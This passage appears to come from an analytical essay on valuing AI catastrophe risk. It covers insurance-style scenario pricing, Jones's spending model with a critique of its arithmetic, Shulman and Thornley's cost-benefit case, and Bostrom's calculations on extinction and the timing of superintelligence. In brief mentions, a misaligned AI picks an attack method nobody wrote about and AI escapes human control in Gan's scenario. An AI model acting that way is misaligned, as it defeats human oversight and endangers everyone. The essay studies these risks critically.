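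In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down. Suppose underwriters expected such an attack once in 50 years, with 1,000 deaths. They might also expect an AI-assisted attack on the power grid once in 200 years, with 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies frequency by severity and adds the results:

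(1/50 × 1,000) + (1/200 × 10,000) = 70 expected deaths a year

An analyst who counted only past events would estimate zero deaths a year. Carpenter and colleagues allow that the analyst might think of some of these dangers without help. If those dangers made up a fifth of the risk, the analyst would estimate 14 deaths a year and miss the other 56.

The stories also need to include a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway case, a developer might notice the request for a nerve agent and alert the security services, who could watch the laboratories where someone might make it. Underwriters could then price the risk of the attack with and without that safeguard. If the safeguard halved the frequency of the attack, it would save ten lives a year on average, worth $100 million at the American value per life. This method would show how a rule works, which a break-even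 analysis does not, and would provide much of the guidance on developing scenarios that Farber found missing from Circular A-4.

### Why writers and underwriters should stay apart

Scenario writers have to invent a frightening, detailed disaster, and after weeks of work they may come to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore have a separate group estimate the probability, and that group is free to decide that a vivid story has almost no chance of coming true. The separation matters most for what they call red line events, whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would delay or ban an AI system. If the writers also estimated the probability, one bad estimate could trigger a ban.

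Having separate underwriters price the story doesn't help if they are just as anxious or complacent as the people who wrote it. The paper's argument that underwriters would correct an exaggerated story assumes that they make smaller errors when the catastrophe is larger. The opposite seems more likely, because underwriters have priced insurance against many warehouse fires and some terrorist attacks but have never seen anything like an AI system that kills a tenth of humanity.

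A detailed story makes damage easier to estimate, but its exact events will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters must therefore estimate the frequency of a family of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide where one family ends and the next begins so that no attack is counted twice. Detail can also make a disaster seem more likely when it should seem less likely, as apparently happened when the survey of AI researchers mentioned loss of control. And because every new story adds to the total, an agency that commissioned a hundred would probably report a greater danger than one that commissioned ten. The paper proposes stopping when another round would cost more than the improvement in the estimate is worth, but an agency would have to guess when it had reached that point.

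### The terrorism precedent

American insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the Treasury Department sends them hypothetical attack scenarios and asks what they would have to pay. One scenario described a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, exploding at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It gave the wind speed and the districts the fallout would reach. Insurers had to estimate losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

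*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government repeat the Treasury's Atlanta exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise is good evidence that insurers can estimate damage from an event that has never happened. They know which buildings they cover and how many people work there. But they mainly estimated losses and did not need to estimate the probability of the attack, which is the number missing from the AI debate. The government could copy the Treasury's method for estimating severity with some confidence, but it would have to try something new to estimate frequency.

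### No claims history, and nobody left to pay

Underwriters are usually good at their work because they learn from claims. An insurer that charges too little for flood cover loses money and raises its premiums. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters get no such feedback on imagined catastrophes. They model the resulting mistakes as random errors that average out to zero, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. But if every underwriter shared the same false belief about AI, the errors would not average out, and asking more underwriters would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the frequencies are still subjective, though a published explanation would at least let critics challenge the reasoning step by step.

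Underwriters in this scheme would give estimates without offering insurance, so they would lose nothing by being wrong. Gabriel Weil, writing in the same magazine as Carpenter, would instead require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so insurers would risk their own capital. This would give them a stronger incentive to estimate accurately, but only for losses they could pay. Suppose an insurer has $50 billion and covers a one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it has. A premium based on the insurer's expected loss would be far too low.

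Publishing the scenarios could also be dangerous. Terrorists might learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might choose a method that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some secret, but a European court that followed *Pfizer* would expect the scientific advice behind a restriction to be transparent. An agency might therefore have to justify a rule with a weaker scenario than the one that persuaded it.

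For extinction, the financial incentive disappears because nobody would survive to make or pay a claim. A company that ignored the risk would therefore do better in every year in which humanity survived. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, so someone must already have chosen a limit like those that determined Weitzman's results. Underwriters could still help with the earlier steps, such as the theft of a model or the failure of a power grid, because they know something about similar events. But they would be guessing as much as the forecasters were about the chance that such a failure would go on to kill everyone.

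## Jones's calculation of what to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within about a decade, which is lower than the median answers in surveys of AI researchers. He then uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis to calculate how much spending that risk would justify, with the same value per life that American agencies use and no weight on future generations. Most of the amounts he calculates are very large, but his formula gives zero if the risk is only one in 1,000.

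### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People could spread the payment over time, since it protects all their remaining years. If the danger is up to two decades away, Jones suggests that spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be appropriate. This figure is for eliminating the risk completely, so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

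Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. He admits that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. The comparison is also loose because people who stayed at home protected themselves first, whereas someone who pays for AI safety protects everyone equally. The economist Danial Lashkari further objects in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid's deaths and the cost of avoiding them were fairly clear, while for AI both are speculative.

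### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β is a discount for time. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar buys safety worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

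s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. It is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. With a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent, so a country should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income.

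That guess treats effectiveness as constant, but effectiveness changes with the amount spent. For a full solution, Jones has to assume a curve that relates spending to risk. He assumes that some of the risk cannot be removed, and that each additional year's worth of GDP spent removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
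| Chance of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population. Making safety spending more effective can lower the best level, because a country then needs less of it.

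Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the simulations, zero in 33.1 per cent, and between the two in fewer than 2 per cent.

### Why a risk of one in 1,000 gives zero

Jones derives a simple test for whether to spend anything. Spending is worthwhile only if

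effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

In this test, effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 at baseline. Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, because the average person will have fewer years left by then. The removable risk is 0.5 per cent, so willingness to pay is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the result is 0.3. The best amount to spend is then zero, because the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety and later dollars buy even less.

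Unlike Weitzman, whose theorem allows unlimited losses, Jones counts only people alive today and assigns each life a fixed dollar value. The expected loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, while the cost of a given safety measure stays the same.

### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

The baseline result of 3 is hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. According to slides Jones presented in August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. This costs $85,000 per person, but at $10 million per life the reduction is worth only $25,000 per person.

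The recommended 15.8 per cent has the same problem. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP, or 6 per cent a year for ten years, so no country should pay more than that to eliminate it. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years would total 158 per cent of a year's GDP and still leave a third of the removable risk in place.

The cause appears to be that the equation uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares the benefit with the consumption lost in only one year. If all ten years of cost are included, the number of years cancels out of the test and the baseline result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend on a 1 per cent risk is zero.

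The next table compares the solutions to Jones's full equation, which is slightly more generous than the rounded test, with the solutions when all ten years of cost are counted.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP a year, Jones's equation | Best share with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
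| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The threshold for spending anything rises from a risk of 0.24 per cent to one of 2.4 per cent. The risk in the simulations is never above 2 per cent, so most of them would probably result in zero spending. Someone who accepts the 5 per cent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would still spend 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. The $100,000 calculation is unaffected, because it spreads one total over the years.

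### What the first dollar buys

These zeros also depend on the curve Jones chose. On his curve, the first dollar spent is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar would be if the whole first year's GDP were spent. In practice, the cheapest precautions may remove far more risk per dollar than later ones.

Suppose instead that the share of removable risk eliminated rises with the square root of spending, and that spending a year's GDP still eliminates half. The first 1 per cent of a year's GDP then eliminates 5 per cent of the removable risk, compared with 0.7 per cent on Jones's curve. For a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, the best total is about $7 billion, even with every year of cost included. On this curve, the best amount shrinks with the risk but never reaches zero, because the first dollars spent remove so much risk per dollar.

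Nobody knows which curve is more accurate. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Jones's 50 per cent is a guess, and the wide range in his simulations reflects that uncertainty.

Asteroid defence is a real case in which spending on a tiny risk was worthwhile. In *Existential AI risk*, a published response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) puts the annual chance of a collision that destroys the United States or a substantial part of it at about one in 400,000. She guesses that American spending of at most $3 billion, including a successful deflection test in 2022, has halved that chance. Over ten years this prevents about 4,000 American deaths on average, at a cost of roughly $750,000 each. Jones uses $7.5 million per life for a danger ten years away, and at that value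 the programme is worth ten times its cost, even though the ten-year risk is about one in 40,000 rather than one in 1,000. However, AI safety researchers have nothing comparable to the 2022 test.

Chevalier sees a problem in the same figures. If asteroid defence is such a bargain, the United States should have bought much more of it. She suggests that either people consider extinction less bad than the sum of everyone's individual deaths, or they have trouble understanding very small risks, but she doesn't choose between these explanations. In a 2023 poll, only 9 per cent of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so indifference is unlikely to fully explain the low spending.

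### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Jones presents his result as an argument that doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a political case for arguing this way. They advise longtermists, people who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, to rely on cost-benefit analysis when they lobby governments.

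Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

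Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccine research, a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's chance of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
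2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a 7 per cent discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if the benefit to children born later is ignored. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. Their result is much less secure if life is given a lower value. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, which is closer to the figures health economists often use, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412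 billion and barely covers the cost.

They conclude that spending is justified at a risk not far above Jones's because they assume it is much more effective. Their package costs about 1.3 per cent of one year's GDP and removes about 5 per cent of the risk. On Jones's baseline curve, the same money would remove less than 0.5 per cent. Their evidence for the larger effect is thin. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

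The result also depends on the probability. If the package always removed the same share of the risk, their cautious version would fail once the risk per decade fell below about 1.1 per cent, and their most favourable version would fail below about 0.09 per cent. Ord's figure for AI makes up more than half of the total, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative.

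They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, far less than for pandemics, which account for most of the rest of the cost. On their cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This claim is much easier to defend than Jones's case for spending several per cent of GDP.

### What democracies can accept

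Shulman and Thornley argue that concern for future people would justify policies that voters would reject. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices for even a minuscule reduction in extinction risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies asking them for much more than is in their interest.

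They also argue that this restraint would sacrifice little safety, because the best measures against extinction already pass a cost-benefit test and each additional measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct if it does, for a combined risk of 1 per cent. Halving one of these chances removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

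This reasoning works better for laboratories and vaccines than for AI. The most effective protection against AI might be a long delay in development, which could fail a cost-benefit test because it would postpone AI's benefits. In that case, what voters would accept could differ greatly from what a longtermist would want.

Longtermists might treat cost-benefit analysis as a first step and quietly push for more. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists should commit themselves not to do this, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens and partly because people will cooperate only with a movement they trust. Longtermists could still openly persuade the public, they say. For example, if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for shelters in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

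### Cheaper lives and other countries

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Jones's use of $10 million per life. Good charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less. The objection is serious for a donor who cares about everyone equally, but such a donor should also count the foreigners whom AI safety would protect, which narrows the gap considerably. Shulman and Thornley's package would save five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. The charities still cost far less per life, and the evidence that they work is much better. The comparison matters less to an American agency, which counts mainly American lives.

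National governments also face a free-rider problem, because if American research makes AI safer, every country benefits whether or not it contributes. Chevalier notes that Europe and the United States pay for almost all asteroid defence while other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be harder to solve for AI, because countries also profit from developing it, and some might respond to American restraint by taking more risks. Shulman and Thornley argue that since all countries benefit, they could share the cost of precautions too expensive for any one of them.

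Lashkari questions whether safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI down, but Jones's model treats AI progress as fixed and calculates only how much to spend on protection. An earlier paper by Jones considered the choice about development. If AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, people with a mild aversion to risk would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2 per cent or less. If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25 per cent. Slowing development could therefore mean forgoing enormous benefits, which the 2025 calculation leaves out.

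### From the model to policy

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1 per cent of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. According to the article, the right amount was zero in a third of the simulations. With each American life valued at $10 million, spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only a third as much, so that much would be justified only if safety spending were nearly three times as effective as he assumed, or the risk nearly three times as high.

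Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up computing power for this research. In Gan's main scenario, AI has a 75 per cent chance of permanently escaping human control during an 18-month burst of progress. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent and reduces the services customers receive over the period by 11.5 per cent. These figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. They imply that safety research is far more productive than Jones assumed.

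Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, discussed Jones's paper in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh thinks markets and governments spend too little on preventing extinction because future people cannot vote or pay, countries can rely on one another's efforts, and companies earn more from powerful technology than from safeguards. He accepts that the probabilities may be unknowable in Knight's sense, but would keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

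Leigh cites "above 8 per cent of GDP" as Jones's baseline, but that figure is the average of the simulations. The baseline is 15.8 per cent, though Jones also blurs the two in his conclusion. Leigh does not mention the simulations in which the best amount to spend was zero, and he proposes no budget. His main recommendation is that governments consider how any powerful new technology affects the "hazard rate", the chance of extinction in a given period, as well as jobs and growth. In the United States, according to Chevalier, the 2026 plans of Congress and the president maintained spending on asteroid defence but reduced it on AI risk.

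## Bostrom's two calculations about superintelligence

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped find the gap in RHIC's safety argument, has calculated the value of avoiding extinction both with and without them. When he counted everyone who might ever live, he found that even a slight cut in the risk of extinction was worth an enormous delay in technology. But he also found that, if only people now alive count, they could gain from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) even if it would probably kill them all.

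### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

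Bostrom argued for safety over speed, although these figures seem to favour the fastest possible progress. A delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would destroy. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A more cautious count, which leaves out space travel and computerised minds, comes from Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Now suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million. Its expected benefit is

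10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. A project that was certain to save a million people would do only a hundredth as much good.

With space settlement and computerised minds, Bostrom's lower bound on future lives rises to 10⁵². He gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right and multiplied it by a reduction in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He put the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, but either number is far larger than the benefit of any ordinary project.

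Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok for people who want to help humanity as a whole, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin. Since the worst case is extinction whatever people choose, he joked that maximin would have everyone start partying.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Huge numbers of future lives make expected-value reasoning vulnerable to fanaticism. Phillips-Robins imagines an official choosing between an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand people and research with a tiny chance of stopping terrorists from causing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, suggests that even hardened utilitarians may find Bostrom's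 10⁵² calculation troubling.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrated the problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10²⁰ people. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 100 million deaths, so the victim should pay. The mugger can overcome any further doubt by threatening more people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the same idea to an AI system whose only goal is to maximise paperclips. Anyone who threatened to eradicate paperclips across the universe could extract resources from it.

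Most people would refuse to pay, but it is hard to find a principle that justifies refusing. Phillips-Robins illustrates the difficulty with a series of trades. A 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. Reducing that chance by another one part in 100,000 also seems worthwhile if the number of lives saved becomes vastly larger. Each further trade looks as good as the last, but after about 1.4 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every trade must prefer that chance to saving one life for certain.

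Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- It is timid, sometimes passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, allowing A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

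### Three ways to resist tiny probabilities

Some philosophers put an upper limit on value, so that additional lives eventually add almost nothing. The mugger then gains little by promising larger numbers. But such a theory is timid, because close to the limit no number of extra lives can justify even a very small risk to what people already have. Someone also has to choose the limit, and that choice can determine the result, as in Weitzman's climate calculations.

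Another approach treats any sufficiently small probability as zero. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a disaster could happen in a hundred ways, each with a one-in-10-million chance. Ignoring each one means ignoring a total risk of about one in 100,000, ten times the threshold. The rule also fits Bostrom's argument badly, because the tiny probability in his example is the reduction in risk from one project, while he cited estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century. If governments ignored every small reduction, they could reject thousands of modest projects that together would remove much of the danger.

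Phillips-Robins prefers scepticism about extraordinary claims. Someone reasoning this way starts with a general idea of how much good or harm a kind of action usually does, and treats a wildly different estimate as probably mistaken. Suppose the chance that a mugger is telling the truth is one divided by the square of the number of people threatened. A threat to kill ten people then has a one-in-100 chance of being real, so the expected loss is a tenth of a life. A threat to kill a billion has an expected loss of only a billionth of a life, so exaggerating makes the threat less persuasive.

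This is a good answer to the mugger, who can invent any number. It works less well against warnings about AI, because the eight billion people at risk exist, and the reasons for thinking AI might kill them don't depend on how many descendants they could have. Scepticism is more useful against the claim that a particular project would make a measurable difference to the risk.

### Thorstad's smaller future

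In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly exaggerate the value of reducing extinction risk, even for people who care about the distant future. Bostrom's figures are for a reduction in risk over humanity's whole future, but most projects affect only the next few decades. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would need an average extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century.

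Thorstad also criticises calculations that leave out the risks a project does not reduce. If every century carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people per century, the expected number of future lives would be 10 billion, and Bostrom's one-in-100-million reduction in extinction risk this century would save 100 lives on average instead of 100 million.

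The third mistake is to assume that future people will fill all the available space. Populations may shrink, and settling new planets may be slow. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad tests this assumption with a model of space settlement by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If each planet takes 1,000 years to settle, the model favours work on existential risk only if the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145 per cent a century, which is almost ten times lower than the limit with faster settlement.

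Much of the lost value returns if the danger is temporary. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects his conclusion, and defenders of the larger estimates can point out that even a small chance of lasting safety keeps the expected value high. If that chance is 1 per cent, Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth about a million lives.

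Thorstad's criticism is still damaging because the argument now depends on an untestable prediction about the next billion years. His criticism does much less to weaken the case for protecting people already alive.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responds to calls for a ban on superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

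The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom had anticipated the result in *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that someone with this view should emphasise speed, because advanced technology has to arrive before today's people die. The 2026 paper calculates how much risk someone with this view should accept for that speed.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching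 increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40/1,400 ≈ 0.029

x < 0.971

People would therefore live longer on average as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be one-third. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be two-thirds.

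The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on medical advances that nobody has made. It also assumes that 1,400 years of life is 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, so some of his later models include aversion to risk.

### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. The timing model compares the reduction in risk from waiting another year with the chance of dying during that year. For someone with 40 years of remaining life expectancy, that chance is about 2.5 per cent.

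Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 20 per cent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. But it also brings a 2.5 per cent chance of missing a launch that has an 80 per cent chance of success, a loss of two points. The best wait is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a year of research gains five points and loses 1.25, so the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

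The table gives the best waits with and without a discount rate of 3 per cent a year:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 20% starting risk | 20%, discounted | 50% starting risk | 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
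| 99% | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast research progress both favour an early launch. If research reduces a 50 per cent risk by only a hundredth each year, the first year of waiting gains half a percentage point but loses 1.25. If research removes 99 per cent of the risk each year, the risk falls to half a per cent within a year, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified between these extremes, when research is slow but still achieves more each year than people lose by waiting.

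Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit of superintelligence is far in the future. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. At 7 per cent, the higher of the two rates that American agencies use, it would be 26 per cent, so the choice of discount rate can reverse the decision.

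Higher quality of life after the launch favours an earlier date, while risk aversion favours a later one. When the model includes both and a 3 per cent discount rate, the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The launch would then still have a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause before full deployment

So far, Bostrom has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research progresses at a steady rate. He then adds a period before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Later progress should slow as they solve the easier problems.

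In one scenario, research reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A risk of 20 per cent falls to about 14 per cent after the first four months and 10 per cent a year later. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, including the fast progress but ending before most of the slow progress. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, the best pause is under four months.

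The same reasoning favours reaching AGI sooner. If AGI would otherwise take five years and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best course in the model is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on the guess that researchers will learn much faster after AGI exists, and on developers being willing to stop once they have a system that could make them rich.

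Testing could make the pause more useful. In another version of the calculation, researchers do not know how dangerous the system is and test it as they improve it. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by about a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. As with the EU's rules, testing helps only if the tests are informative and the developer acts on the results.

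A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would also justify waiting longer. If people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission is serious because the argument's urgency comes from the lack of other ways to extend life.

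### Consent, preferences and killing 97 per cent

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores future generations and measures mainly people's well-being, not what they want. Many people care about humanity's future, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that the paper never discusses consent. In 2016, Häggström had worried that politicians might take Bostrom's earlier calculation about future lives literally, so he objects to using either calculation to guide policy.

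Bostrom replied to similar criticism under his paper by returning to the surgery comparison. He argued that a patient makes the final decision, but an analysis of the risks can inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. However, surgery endangers only the patient, while launching superintelligence would endanger people who had refused to accept the risk.

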